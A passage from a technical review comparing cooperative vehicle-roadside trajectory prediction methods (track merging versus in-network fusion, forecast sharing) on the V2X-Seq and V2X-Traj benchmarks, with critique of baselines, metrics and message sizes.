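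HiVT's minADE fell by 0.28 m, slightly more than its minFDE. A better speed estimate should help most at the end of the forecast, because the position error caused by a wrong speed grows over time. A similar improvement all along the path looks more like the removal of a constant offset. Some of that offset could come from the scoring. If the reference positions are merged from both views, a vehicle-only predictor is scored against merged positions but receives only the vehicle's view as input, while PP-VIC's input is already merged in the same way.

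The pretraining result weakens the case for live data. With no roadside data at test time, pretrained HiVT had a lower minFDE and a much lower miss rate than HiVT with live merging. Its minADE hardly changed, so pretraining seems to have improved its forecasts of where road users would end up rather than its estimates of where they were.

Part of the benefit of roadside data may therefore come from having more training examples. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2024) support this explanation in *PPT*, whose method does not need a second view of the scene. They found that pretraining predictors on unedited tracks from off-the-shelf detectors and trackers improved forecasting, particularly when labelled data was scarce.

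Pretraining may also have helped HiVT in a way that would not carry over to another city. The roadside scenes come from the same 28 intersections as the test scenes, so HiVT could learn how traffic moves through those intersections. More seriously, the pretraining data may also include roadside recordings of the evaluation scenes themselves. The appendix describes the 80,000 roadside scenes as an enlargement of the roadside half of the paired set. Yu and colleagues say they pretrained on these scenes and do not mention removing the roadside halves of the evaluation scenes. If those stayed in, HiVT had already trained on another view of some of the futures it was later tested on.

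A fairer comparison would give the live system the same pretraining and check whether merging still reduced the error, but the published results don't include that run. Even if merging didn't improve the average score, live data would still be useful, because a pretrained network may have learned that pedestrians often cross at a certain corner but can't detect the one who is behind a truck there now.

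### The same baseline, trained again

Yu and colleagues trained HiVT for 30 epochs (passes through the training data). Chen and colleagues trained it for 64 and got a minFDE of 2.16 m using only vehicle data. This is better than both original results that used roadside data, so the original HiVT was probably undertrained. Pretraining may have helped partly because it added more training. In the 64-epoch runs, live merging lowered minFDE by only 0.05 m, to 2.11 m, and the miss rate stayed at 0.31.

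In *Learning Cooperative Trajectory Representations for Motion Forecasting*, Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a larger version of HiVT and found a bigger gain, 0.18 m. Wu and colleagues merged the tracks with their own method and found that HiVT's end-point error rose slightly. Both teams also tested DenseTNT, a successor to TNT, and Wu and colleagues added LaneGCN, which represents the lanes as a graph. In the table, each pair of figures shows the vehicle-only result first, then the result with live roadside tracks.

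| Predictor | Study | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | Yu and colleagues | 1.55 → 1.27 | 2.59 → 2.36 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| HiVT | Chen and colleagues | 1.34 → 1.28 | 2.16 → 2.11 | 0.31 → 0.31 |
| HiVT | Ruan and colleagues | 1.28 → 1.12 | 2.15 → 1.97 | 0.31 → 0.30 |
| HiVT | Wu and colleagues | 1.43 → 1.29 | 2.36 → 2.43 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| DenseTNT | Ruan and colleagues | 1.71 → 1.84 | 2.43 → 2.56 | 0.27 → 0.28 |
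| DenseTNT | Wu and colleagues | 1.97 → 1.79 | 3.68 → 2.88 | 0.45 → 0.37 |
| LaneGCN | Wu and colleagues | 1.48 → 1.45 | 3.03 → 2.96 | 0.44 → 0.41 |

HiVT's vehicle-only minFDE varies by 0.44 m between studies, more than live roadside data reduced it in any of them. The studies report single figures with no spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.05 m could easily be chance. The miss rate is steadier, and for HiVT it never changed by more than one percentage point in either direction. HiVT's minADE did fall in all four comparisons. In three of them it fell by about as much as minFDE, which again fits an offset better than improved prediction of where cars are going.

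DenseTNT's predictions got worse with merged tracks in one study and much better in the other. Ruan and colleagues attribute the decline to merging the tracks frame by frame. When the vehicle and roadside sensors give different positions for an object, the merged position falls between them, and its errors carry over into the prediction. A track that switches from one sensor to another can also contain a sideways jump like the one calculated earlier.

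Tracking errors add to the problem. *V2X-RECT* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points to identity switches, where a tracker gives one road user a new number partway through or transfers one road user's number to another. The system looks for vehicle tracks that match several roadside tracks. If those roadside tracks exist at the same time, it infers that the vehicle's tracker has combined several road users and splits the track. If they never overlap in time, it joins them as pieces of one broken track. Removing this correction raised the system's minFDE only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.83 m.

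PP-VIC is also slow, but this does not affect its benchmark scores, which are calculated as if latency were zero. Ruan and colleagues timed the merging at 161 ms and HiVT at another 53 ms on a single graphics card. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers about 2.1 m in that time, slightly more than the end-point error that counts as a miss. Extrapolation could correct for most of this movement, but the merging alone takes longer than the 100 ms between frames.

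### CoPAD: a predictor built for merged tracks

CoPAD, the 2025 system by Wu and colleagues, also merges tracks before predicting. Its Hungarian matching and Kalman filter produce a single set of tracks, so the network does not need a separate encoder for each view. It has 3.2 million parameters, compared with 5.0 million for V2X-Graph, which combines the views inside the network.

For every past frame, CoPAD builds a graph that links each road user to others within a set radius and to nearby lanes. A past time attention module then relates each frame to a window of earlier ones. The network expands the result into six candidate futures, and a mode attention module relates these to one another to make them more diverse. For each candidate, the decoder estimates one anchor at the midpoint of the path and one at its end, then uses them to produce the complete trajectory.

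With the vehicle's data alone, CoPAD had a minFDE of 2.30 m and a miss rate of 0.33. With merged tracks, these fell to 2.00 m and 0.29. This is better evidence than most of the HiVT reruns because all three metrics improved, and minFDE improved more than minADE (0.30 m against 0.18 m), which a constant offset would not explain. However, it is a single comparison by the system's own developers, who leave communication delays to future work.

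Wu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system to find out what each contributed:

| Version of CoPAD | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with merged tracks | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| No anchors | 2.08 | 0.32 |
| No mode attention | 2.11 | 0.32 |
| No roadside data | 2.31 | 0.33 |
| Network features from the two views joined | 2.42 | 0.35 |
| Network features from the two views added | 2.43 | 0.35 |
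| No past time attention | 3.25 | 0.48 |

Removing roadside data hurt CoPAD's predictions more than removing the anchors or mode attention, but far less than removing past time attention.

Adding or joining the two views' features gave worse predictions than using no roadside data, which the team attributes to the many missing frames. This result is evidence only against these simple ways of combining features. V2X-Graph and Chen and colleagues' V2INet combine them with attention and have minFDEs of 2.03 and 1.98 m, about the same as CoPAD's.

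Wu and colleagues write that every model did better with cooperative data, but in their own results HiVT's end-point predictions got slightly worse, as measured by minFDE and miss rate. The same merging method helped CoPAD. Perhaps a network needs to be designed or tuned for merged tracks before it can benefit from them, but each model was run only once, so the difference could also be noise.

Later systems have much lower errors. *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* (2025) feeds PP-VIC's merged tracks to a predictor that also uses traffic lights and the junction's layout. Kong and colleagues list its minFDE as 1.34 m and their own system's as 0.80 m. Forecasts can evidently be accurate when tracks are merged first. But the comparison includes no vehicle-only run of either system, so it doesn't show how much of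 the improvement came from roadside data.

### What the average hides about occlusion

These scores are averages over all target road users, most of whom the vehicle may have seen clearly. Suppose that 5% of targets are largely hidden from the vehicle and have a minFDE of 8 m, while the other 95% have a minFDE of 2 m. The average is 2.3 m. If roadside data cuts the error for the hidden targets to 3 m, the average falls by only 0.25 m. The miss rate does not change, because 3 m still counts as a miss.

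If merging also adds 0.2 m of error for every visible target, the average error falls by just 0.06 m, close to what Chen and colleagues measured. A small average gain is therefore consistent with either a large benefit for occluded road users or a very slight improvement in every forecast.

As on most benchmarks, the average may exclude road users whom the vehicle never detects. Chen and colleagues, for example, define their task as forecasting the road users observed from the vehicle, so their evaluation does not count any others that the system reveals.

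None of the V2X-Seq forecasting studies above divides its results by how well the vehicle could see the target. Kong and colleagues come closest, with a breakdown by traffic density. V2INet's minFDE was 1.96 m in scenes with fewer than 190 road users and about 2.5 m in scenes with 390 to 590, while their own system stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 m throughout. Dense traffic probably causes more occlusion, but it also changes how people drive, so the two effects are hard to separate.

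Researchers do report results by severity of occlusion for earlier stages of the pipeline. *FFBL-Coop* (2026) does this for tracking on V2X-Seq. Wan, Keen and Vinel (2026), in *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction*, do it for detection, using the smaller part of the dataset that includes raw sensor data. Merging vehicle and roadside detections raised recall, the share of road users found, from 52% to 91% for cars labelled fully invisible to the vehicle, but lowered it from 68% to 63% for fully visible cars.

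The vehicle detected half of the cars labelled fully invisible to it, which should not be possible, so the label must be looser than it sounds. For invisible cyclists, recall was 42% from the vehicle, 12% from the roadside and 88% after merging. If all three figures covered the same cyclists, recall after merging could be at most 54%, so they presumably cover different sets.

Wan and colleagues also forecast the movement of cars from their own detections instead of the dataset's cleaner tracks. They used a score out of 100 that requires the detection to be within 2 m and the end of the forecast within 4 m. Merging tracks before prediction raised the score from 4.9 to 12.2, although roadside data alone reached 9.8. The vehicle-only minFDE was 37.9 m after just 3 s, so the test mostly shows how badly an ordinary predictor performs on broken tracks. The team did not split these forecasts by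 visibility.

Two studies outside V2X-Seq come closer to the missing result. In a study of sharing between vehicles, Abdel Madjid and colleagues report separate forecast errors for road users the ego vehicle sees and those only the other vehicles see. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) added errors to V2X positions in Argoverse 2 and fed the noisy positions to a predictor trained on clean tracks. The predictor lost more accuracy when the vehicle could see less of the target. Merged tracks may therefore be least reliable for the road users the vehicle sees least, which is where the predictor most needs them, at least when it has trained only on clean tracks.

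V2X-Seq already has much of the data needed for a similar breakdown. Each merged track records which vehicle and roadside tracks it came from, so researchers could count how many of the 50 observed frames include vehicle data for each target. They could then report separate errors for targets whose vehicle history is complete, has gaps or is missing.

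## Fusing whole histories inside the prediction network

A merged track has one position per frame, so software has to settle every disagreement between the two views before the predictor runs. A prediction network can instead take in both complete tracks and learn from recorded traffic how much to rely on each. V2X-Graph, V2INet and V2X-RECT work this way. In the closest comparisons available, V2X-Graph and V2INet forecast better than similar predictors that receive merged tracks. But in tests of V2X-Graph, carelessly adding roadside tracks could make forecasts worse than leaving them out.

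### What merging discards

In the earlier example of a roadside sensor with a 1° heading error, a merged track jumps 1.05 m sideways when it switches from the roadside's positions to the vehicle's. At ten frames a second, this looks like a sideways speed of 10.5 m/s. Neither original track has this jump. In both, the car moves forward about 1 m per frame, and a constant offset doesn't affect a network that works from these frame-to-frame displacements. The heading error also rotates the roadside displacements by 1°, but this changes them by less than 2 cm per frame.

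Averaging also removes evidence that at least one view is wrong, such as a 2 m gap between the two positions they give for a cyclist. A network given both tracks could learn to spread its forecasts more widely when they disagree. It could also learn which kinds of track tend to be inaccurate, whereas a Kalman filter relies on the uncertainty specified for each sensor.

The drawback is that the network must learn to match tracks that belong together, or to forecast without matching them. It needs training scenes recorded from both views, and what it learns about the reliability of roadside data applies to the sensors in those scenes. Engineers also no longer have a merged list to inspect for errors.

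### How V2X-Graph works

Ruan and colleagues represent a scene as a graph. Every vehicle track, roadside track and lane segment is a node, and the links between nodes determine which information the network combines. For each track $i$, the network first encodes the displacements:

$$v_i^{\text{mot}}=\text{SelfAttn}\big(\text{MLP}(R_i\,(p_i^t-p_i^{t-1}))+e^t\big).$$

Here $p_i^t$ is the position at frame $t$, $R_i$ rotates the displacement into the road user's own heading, MLP is a small neural network, and $e^t$ marks the time step. Self-attention then relates each frame to the ones before it. The rotation should cancel much of a roadside sensor's heading error, because that error turns the measured displacement and the road user's measured heading by the same angle.

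Displacements are noisier than positions. If position errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, displacement errors have a standard deviation of 0.42 m. A car at 10 m/s moves only 1 m per frame, so the network has to combine many frames to estimate its speed well.

Frames without an observation can't be given a displacement of zero, because that would mean the road user had stopped. V2X-Graph fills them with a learned token, a set of numbers that training adjusts to stand for "missing". As the formula is written, one missing position removes two displacements, so a detector that finds a cyclist only in every other frame supplies none. The network also separately encodes the positions themselves, leaving out missing frames, and this encoding could still use the cyclist's positions.

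A classifier uses the position encodings to decide, for every pair of one vehicle track and one roadside track, whether both belong to the same road user. Researchers call this link prediction, because the classifier predicts which nodes should be linked. Each pair gets its own decision, so one long roadside track can match two fragments of a vehicle track broken by an occlusion. The Hungarian algorithm, applied once to whole tracks, would match it with only one of them.

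Training the classifier requires examples of correct matches, and annotators have not labelled the forecasting scenes. The team therefore generates pseudo-labels, which are labels that software produces instead of people:

1. In each frame, compute the overlap between every vehicle box and every roadside box.
2. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching for that frame.
3. Collect the matches over the whole history and discard pairs of tracks that coincide for too short a time.

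V2X-Seq scenes have about 101 vehicle tracks and 50 roadside tracks on average, which gives roughly 5,000 possible pairs, but perhaps only 50 of them could be true matches. A classifier that rejected every pair would be right about 99% of the time. To reduce this imbalance, the team leaves out pairs whose tracks belong to different types of object, such as a pedestrian and a bus, and pairs whose paths cover separate areas.

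The labels miss some true matches under occlusion, because boxes can overlap only in frames where both sensors detect the road user. If the roadside sensor stops detecting a cyclist just before the vehicle first detects them, the two tracks share no frames and the procedure does not label them as a match. The classifier therefore gets no positive examples of such handovers. When the team corrupted up to 15% of the labels at random, forecast errors rose with the share of corrupted labels, so better labels would probably help.

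### Motion, lanes and interaction

V2X-Graph then passes information along three sets of links. In the motion subgraph, tracks of the same road user exchange information:

$$v_i \leftarrow \text{FFN}\big(v_i+\text{CrossAttn}(v_i,\;v_j+e_{ij})\big)\quad\text{for each matched } j.$$

Cross-attention weights the features of each matched track $j$, and $e_{ij}$ describes how the two tracks relate over time. FFN is another small network. If the vehicle's sensors have tracked a car for half a second and the roadside sensors have tracked it for 5 s, this step can add the longer history to the car's representation.

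The lane subgraph links each track to lane segments within 50 m and includes the segments' turn directions. The interaction subgraph links different road users within each view and across the two views. It excludes matched pairs, because otherwise a car's roadside track would look like a second car in almost the same place.

The interaction links could help in the earlier case of an oncoming car about to brake for a cyclist hidden from the ego vehicle, because the roadside sensor's track of the cyclist can now affect the forecast for the oncoming car. However, the links include only road users observed in the current frame, so the cyclist drops out as soon as the roadside sensor stops detecting them.

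The decoder combines these features and produces six trajectories, each with a probability. During training, it forecasts the road users in both views. Training minimizes the sum of the penalties for wrong associations, inaccurate trajectories and badly assigned probabilities.

### Results on V2X-Seq

V2X-Seq allows a fairly direct comparison, because Ruan and colleagues also ran V2X-Graph without roadside data and with tracks merged by PP-VIC:

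| Input to V2X-Graph | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle tracks only | 1.16 | 2.04 | 0.30 |
| Merged tracks | 1.12 | 1.98 | 0.30 |
| Both sets of tracks, fused in the network | 1.05 | 1.79 | 0.25 |

Merging reduced minFDE by 3%, while fusion in the network reduced it by 12%. With fusion, minFDE fell by more than twice as much as minADE, and the miss rate also fell. Fusion therefore seems more likely to have improved the forecast of where road users were going than to have removed a constant offset.

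The comparison setup still favours fusion in two ways. The team designed the network for separate tracks, so the motion subgraph is of little use when the tracks are already merged. The fused version also trains on the futures of roadside tracks, which the vehicle-only version presumably lacks. In the earlier result, pretraining on roadside data helped without any live feed, so part of the 0.25 m may come from this extra training. Running the fused network with its roadside input switched off would give some indication of how much.

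Fusing inside the network is also faster here. In the team's tests, V2X-Graph took 51.5 ms, about the same as HiVT alone, and it needs no separate merging step. A car moving at 10 m/s travels about half a metre in that time, compared with 2.1 m in the time PP-VIC and HiVT take together.

### V2X-Traj: when roadside tracks make forecasts worse

Ruan and colleagues also built a second dataset, V2X-Traj, to test sharing among more than two views. Each of its 10,102 scenes contains separately stored tracks from two autonomous vehicles and one roadside device. The recordings come from 28 intersections in Beijing, with the same kinds of sensor as V2X-Seq. Each scene lasts 8 s, and the predictor uses the first 4 s to forecast the rest. The dataset also includes lane maps and traffic-light timings. The tracks come from automatic detection and tracking, and on average they last 51 of the 80 frames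 for cars and 21 for pedestrians.

The team scored the tracks the ego vehicle recorded for turns, lane changes and changes of speed, and chose one in each scene as the target. The reference future is therefore probably what the ego vehicle observed. This avoids one problem with V2X-Seq, where the reference tracks are merged from both views and may favour merged input. But a road user the ego vehicle never detected cannot be a target, and one hidden for most of the scene is unlikely to be.

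The team compared V2X-Graph with DenseTNT and HDGT, a larger network that treats each kind of road user and lane differently. DenseTNT and HDGT received each shared track as another road user, which is the simplest way to include it. The table gives minFDE in metres.

| Predictor | Vehicle-only | With second vehicle | With roadside | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseTNT | 2.09 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 2.24 |
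| HDGT | 1.48 | 1.57 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| V2X-Graph | 1.56 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.13 |

Adding roadside tracks raised DenseTNT's error by 12% and HDGT's by 7%, but lowered V2X-Graph's by 17%. Miss rates rose from 25% to 29% for DenseTNT and from 14% to 16% for HDGT, and fell from 17% to 13% for V2X-Graph. More information about the scene therefore doesn't guarantee a better forecast, even on recorded data with no added delay.

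Duplicates are one likely cause. If the roadside places a car 1 m from where the vehicle places it, DenseTNT and HDGT receive two overlapping cars that move together, which does not happen in real traffic. They may then forecast the target's path as if it were responding to a neighbour that does not exist.

Duplicate tracks cannot be the full explanation, though. The second vehicle probably adds more of them than the roadside sensors do, since it contributes about 82 tracks per scene and they contribute about 40. Yet the second vehicle's tracks slightly improved DenseTNT's forecasts, while the roadside tracks made them much worse. Roadside tracks may also differ more from the ego vehicle's tracks, either in their offsets or in how they break up.

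V2X-Graph's 17% improvement is measured against its own vehicle-only run. HDGT had the best vehicle-only result, and V2X-Graph with roadside tracks improves on that by 0.18 m, or 12%.

The project's code page, *V2X-Graph*, from Tsinghua University's AIR-THU institute, lists slightly different figures, including 1.32 m with roadside data, and labels all the results as coming from validation scenes. Testing on V2X-Traj's separate set of 2,020 test scenes would be a stricter check if the developers used the validation scenes to choose their settings.

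### Connecting everything to everything

If a network can learn which inputs matter, explicit matching might be unnecessary. Ruan and colleagues tested this on V2X-Traj with a version of V2X-Graph half as wide as the main one. They compared linking all the tracks with using the predicted associations to choose the links, and counted the average number of links per scene.

| Motion links | Interaction links | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
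|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ego vehicle's view only (986) | 2.09 | 0.27 |
| All tracks (14,191) | All tracks (6,982) | 2.09 | 0.24 |
| All tracks (14,191) | Different road users only (6,788) | 2.18 | 0.25 |
| Matched tracks only (172) | All tracks (6,982) | 2.32 | 0.27 |
| Matched tracks only (175) | Different road users only (6,836) | 1.79 | 0.21 |

Connecting everything left minFDE unchanged at 2.09 m but lowered the miss rate by three percentage points. Guided links reduced minFDE to 1.79 m, which coincidentally matches the main network's score on V2X-Seq.

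Using the associations for only one kind of link was worse than not using shared tracks at all. The strangest result is for matched motion links with unrestricted interaction links, where removing about 150 of the 7,000 interaction links (roughly 2%) lowered the error from 2.32 to 1.79 m. The removed links mainly join two tracks of the same road user. Perhaps the network handles a duplicate badly when one part of it treats the track as the same car and another part treats it as a neighbour. But a half-metre effect from so few links should be confirmed with repeated training runs, and the team reports only one figure for each setup.

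The team also hid the shared tracks from one of the three subgraphs at a time, which gave a minFDE of 2.04, 2.17 or 2.37 m, depending on the subgraph. Two of these are again larger than the 2.09 m without sharing. Partial fusion seems risky in this network, at least at its smaller size.

CoPAD's forecasts on V2X-Seq also got worse when Wu and colleagues simply added or joined the two views' features. Simple fusion has therefore failed for two teams, on two datasets and in three networks other than V2X-Graph.

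### V2INet: attention without explicit matching

V2INet, by Chen and colleagues, improves its forecasts without the matching step. It encodes each view separately with an existing single-vehicle predictor. The team used HiVT, but LaneGCN or another graph-based network could replace it. The encoder represents each road user as a list of 64 numbers, $h_i$ for road user $i$ in the vehicle's view and $h_j$ for road user $j$ in the roadside's.

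A cross-graph attention module then looks up relevant roadside information for each road user in the vehicle's view. Let $x_i-x_j$ be the difference between their last observed positions, and let $h_{ij}$ be the list that combines $h_j$ with this difference. The module computes

$$q_i=W^Q h_i,\qquad k_{ij}=W^K h_{ij},\qquad u_{ij}=W^V h_{ij},$$

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_{ij}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i^\top k_{il}/\sqrt{d})},\qquad m_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,u_{ij}.$$

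The matrices $W$ are learned, and $d$ is the length of the vectors $q_i$ and $k_{ij}$. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ determines how much road user $j$ from the roadside data contributes to the summary $m_i$.

Suppose the roadside sensor records three tracks near a car: the car's own and those of two other road users. The car's own track gets a score of 4 (the exponent in the formula), and the other two get 1 and 0. The car's own track then receives about 94% of the weight, so the attention works like a soft match. If the roadside sensor misses the car, the other two tracks receive 73% and 27%, because the weights always add up to one. The summary then describes only other road users, whether or not they are relevant.

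A gate then determines how much of this summary to use:

$$g_i=\text{sigmoid}\big(W^{\text{gate}}[h_i,m_i]\big),\qquad \tilde h_i=g_i\odot W^{\text{self}}h_i+(1-g_i)\odot m_i .$$

Each component of $g_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. A value of 0.9 gives the vehicle's view 90% of the weight for that component and the roadside's view 10%. A decoder then produces six trajectories from the fused features $\tilde h_i$. Chen and colleagues also calibrate the uncertainty of the final forecasts, which does not affect the errors discussed here.

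The gate is similar to the Kalman gain in track merging, but it is learned in training rather than computed from stated variances. It can therefore learn to rely more on the roadside data when the vehicle's history is short. The formula contains no explicit measure of a sensor's accuracy, so a newly misaligned roadside unit might still get the weight learned for well-aligned units.

On V2X-Seq, V2INet has a minFDE of 1.98 m and a miss rate of 0.27. The same team trained HiVT for the same number of epochs, and it had a minFDE of 2.11 m and a miss rate of 0.31 even with merged tracks. V2INet uses HiVT as its encoder, so HiVT is a reasonable vehicle-only baseline, although V2INet has extra layers.

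This result seems to conflict with the failure of unguided links in V2X-Graph, but V2INet doesn't treat all tracks alike. It encodes the two views separately, supplies relative positions when it combines them, and uses a gate that can reject the roadside summary. Relative position alone is strong evidence of which tracks belong together, at least when road users are well separated, but it is weaker evidence in a dense crowd. V2INet also treats all road users as the same type, so it has no direct way to tell a pedestrian's track from that of a truck beside them.

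### Which system is more accurate

Chen et al. report that V2INet beats V2X-Graph, with 1.98 m against 2.03 m. However, the published version of V2X-Graph reports 1.79 m, which is better than V2INet's result. The 2.03 m figure probably comes from an earlier preprint and may have been current when Chen et al. wrote their paper. Wu et al. and Kong et al. still used it in late 2025, about a year after V2X-Graph was published. CoPAD's 2.00 m is also worse than V2X-Graph's published result.

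Network size explains part of the difference. The main V2X-Graph network represents each road user with 128 numbers, twice as many as V2INet. The appendix to the published paper also reports a V2X-Seq test of the complete network, apparently in a smaller version with 64 numbers, which had a minFDE of 1.97 m and a miss rate of 0.29. At about the same width, V2X-Graph and V2INet are practically tied on end-point error, and V2INet has a slightly lower miss rate. The published results don't show whether explicit association or learned attention is better.

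### V2X-RECT: a stronger predictor and cleaner tracks

V2X-RECT, which Kong and colleagues published in November 2025, has far lower errors than either, with a minFDE of 0.80 m and a miss rate of 0.09 on V2X-Seq. It repairs identity switches before fusion, as described earlier, then aligns matched tracks and combines their features with cross-attention. V2X-Graph summarizes each history before combining the views, while V2X-RECT is designed to fuse the views at every past time step. This could preserve details such as where a car began to slow down.

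The system also uses traffic lights to filter out redundant interactions, such as those with irrelevant neighbours at a crowded junction. It encodes each light's colour and remaining time, and uses this information to select interactions between road users whom the same light controls. The filter could be risky if it were too strict, because different lights usually control a car that runs a red light and the car it hits, and no light controls a child who steps out between parked cars.

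Removing the module for interactions between road users raised minFDE from 0.80 to 0.92 m, and removing traffic-light information raised it to 0.85 m. As printed, the formula encodes a red light as zero regardless of its remaining time, so the network may not receive all the available traffic-light information.

Most of V2X-RECT's accuracy does not come from sharing. Kong and colleagues also tested it on V2X-Traj with the vehicle's data alone. (They label their tables of shared results V2X-Seq, but the figures for the other systems are those from V2X-Traj.)

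| Predictor on V2X-Traj | Vehicle-only minFDE (m) | With roadside (m) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2X-Graph | 1.56 | 1.30 | 17% |
| V2X-RECT | 0.52 | 0.43 | 17% |

V2X-RECT without roadside data is much more accurate than V2X-Graph with it. Sharing data reduces error by the same proportion in both, but that is 0.26 metres for V2X-Graph and only 0.09 metres for V2X-RECT, whose miss rate falls only from 4% to 3%. For road users the ego vehicle can already see, a better predictor may help more than a roadside sensor.

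Tests with individual parts of V2X-RECT removed support this reading. On V2X-Seq, minFDE rose to 1.19 m without the attention between road users and the map, but only to 0.84 m without the alignment of the two views. Removing identity correction had about the same effect as removing the alignment.

V2X-RECT's very low errors also need an independent check. Kong and colleagues define their metrics for six predicted trajectories but mention ten when discussing example scenes. If the scores used ten, they would not be comparable with the others, because extra predictions can lower the error of the best one but never raise it.

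### What the comparisons leave open

The best evidence on whether to merge tracks or fuse them in the network comes from comparisons within a single study, where the training is most alike. These are the minFDEs on V2X-Seq, in metres:

| Study | Vehicle-only | Tracks merged first | Views fused in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, V2X-Graph | 2.04 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Chen and colleagues, HiVT and V2INet | 2.16 | 2.11 | 1.98 |
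| Wu and colleagues, CoPAD | 2.31 | 2.00 | 2.42 |

Each team's own design did best in its comparisons. Ruan and Chen merged tracks with PP-VIC, which brought little benefit, while Wu and colleagues' merging method reduced the error by 0.31 m. V2X-Graph and V2INet were not tested in these studies with tracks from Wu and colleagues' method, so a good merging procedure might close much of the gap. Wu and colleagues compared their method only with the simplest kinds of feature fusion.

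The networks may also score better because the test scenes resemble the training scenes. Ruan and colleagues cut V2X-Traj's recordings into 8 s segments, then randomly assigned the selected scenes to training, validation and test sets. Neighbouring segments from one recording could therefore end up in different sets, and a network might be tested on a queue of cars it had already trained on. A test at junctions absent from the training data would show whether the fusion methods still work with new sensor positions and blind spots.

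Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that V2X-Graph still depends on the quality of the tracks from each view. If neither view has tracked a road user properly, the network has little usable history to fuse.

Road users whom the vehicle has never detected remain the hardest case. In V2INet, every $h_i$ that reaches the decoder starts from a vehicle track, so a pedestrian detected only by roadside sensors can influence the forecasts for other road users but gets no forecast. V2X-Graph forecasts roadside tracks during training, but in use its decoder works from the ego vehicle's view. To predict that pedestrian's path, the vehicle has to treat the roadside track as a separate road user or receive a forecast already made at the roadside.

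## Sending forecasts instead of observations

If a roadside unit forecasts trajectories and sends them to the vehicle, the vehicle can use them even for a pedestrian it has never detected. The vehicle and the roadside unit each track and predict with their own software, and they only need to share a message format, coordinate system and clock. The vehicle doesn't need a network trained on that unit's sensors, so this approach suits streets where cars and roadside units come from different manufacturers.

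A forecast is also less affected by delay than a single position. If a message arrives 200 ms late, the vehicle can skip the first two points of a forecast with ten points per second and use the rest. The remaining points may already include the start of a turn, which constant-velocity extrapolation would miss.

### How much fits in a message

Forecast messages are smaller than messages that carry neural network features, but much larger than those that carry detections or tracks. A vehicle that receives each road user's latest position ten times a second can build the track itself, but a forecast message has to contain the whole predicted path every time. On V2X-Seq, Wan and colleagues calculated about 350 bytes per frame for detections, 410 for tracks and 4,000 for forecasts.

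The 1,500-byte limit that Abdel Madjid and colleagues adopt is the upper end of the usual message size for 5G vehicle radio. If each coordinate takes 2 bytes, a 2 s trajectory with ten points a second takes 80 bytes. Adding a one-byte variance for each coordinate raises this to 120 bytes, so a message has room for about 12 road users. Without variances, six alternative 5 s trajectories for one road user take 1,200 bytes, which nearly fills a message. Sending six for each of 100 road users would take 120 kilobytes, as much as the larger of the feature messages mentioned earlier. Sending two points a second instead of ten would reduce this to 24 kilobytes.

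Abdel Madjid and colleagues send one trajectory per road user, round the numbers and compress the result. Their average message stayed under the limit on two datasets, but approached or exceeded it on DeepAccident, a simulated dataset with more road users. Larger messages also take longer and get lost more often. In the team's radio model, based on field measurements, the typical delay is about 27 ms for 200 bytes and 53 ms for 1,500 bytes, and one in ten messages above 900 bytes never arrives.

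A sender at a busy junction therefore has to leave some road users out. It is most useful to include those the receiver can't see, but a roadside unit that only broadcasts can't identify them. The format is another obstacle. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), a European standard, covers sharing detected objects, but Abdel Madjid and colleagues had to define their own message for forecasts.

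### Co-MTP: forecasts and the ego vehicle's plan

*Co-MTP* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses both roadside tracks and roadside forecasts. CBMOT, the tracker that PP-VIC also uses, first fills gaps in the vehicle's tracks with roadside positions. The completed tracks and all the original roadside tracks then become nodes in a graph. Including the original tracks lets the network use details that the merging left out. The network learns through attention how much each roadside node matters, without a separate classifier for matching tracks.

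Two more kinds of node represent the roadside's forecasts for other road users and the ego vehicle's planned path. In one recorded scene, a car waits to turn because another car is coming straight on without slowing down. A forecast for the second car helps predict that the first will wait.

The team includes the ego vehicle's plan because other drivers react to what the vehicle does. If a predictor doesn't use the plan, it may never forecast that others will make room, so the ego vehicle yields to everyone. If the plan is the only information about the future, the predictor may forecast that everyone will make room, which encourages aggressive driving. The roadside forecasts are meant to correct this second error.

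Six attention layers process the graph, and a decoder produces six trajectories per road user. The roadside forecasts come from a version of Co-MTP that receives only roadside data.

On V2X-Seq, Co-MTP had a minFDE of 1.15 m and a miss rate of 0.16. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 2.03 m and 0.29 for V2X-Graph, but 2.03 m is the older preprint figure. They also cut each 10 s scene into 20 overlapping samples with 3 s of history, whereas the standard benchmark gives 5 s. The comparison between versions of Co-MTP is more reliable:

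| Input to Co-MTP | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle tracks only | 0.99 | 1.60 | 0.22 |
| Roadside tracks only | 0.94 | 1.51 | 0.21 |
| Merged tracks | 0.91 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| Merged tracks and all roadside tracks | 0.85 | 1.34 | 0.18 |
| The same, with roadside forecasts and the ego plan | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.16 |

Sharing tracks reduced minFDE by 0.26 m. Adding both future inputs reduced it by another 0.19 m, while adding only one reduced it by at most 0.14 m.

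Even that gain would probably be smaller in real driving. The dataset contains no plans, so the team made one by fitting a smooth curve to the path the recording car took afterwards. If the driver braked because a van cut in, the "plan" already includes the braking, and the network can infer that the van will cut in. A real planner has to choose a path before the van cuts in. The version without future inputs, at 1.34 m, is therefore a safer guide to Co-MTP's accuracy. The tests also evaluate only forecasts, so they don't show whether a car with Co-MTP would drive less timidly.

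### I2XTraj: the roadside predicts for everyone

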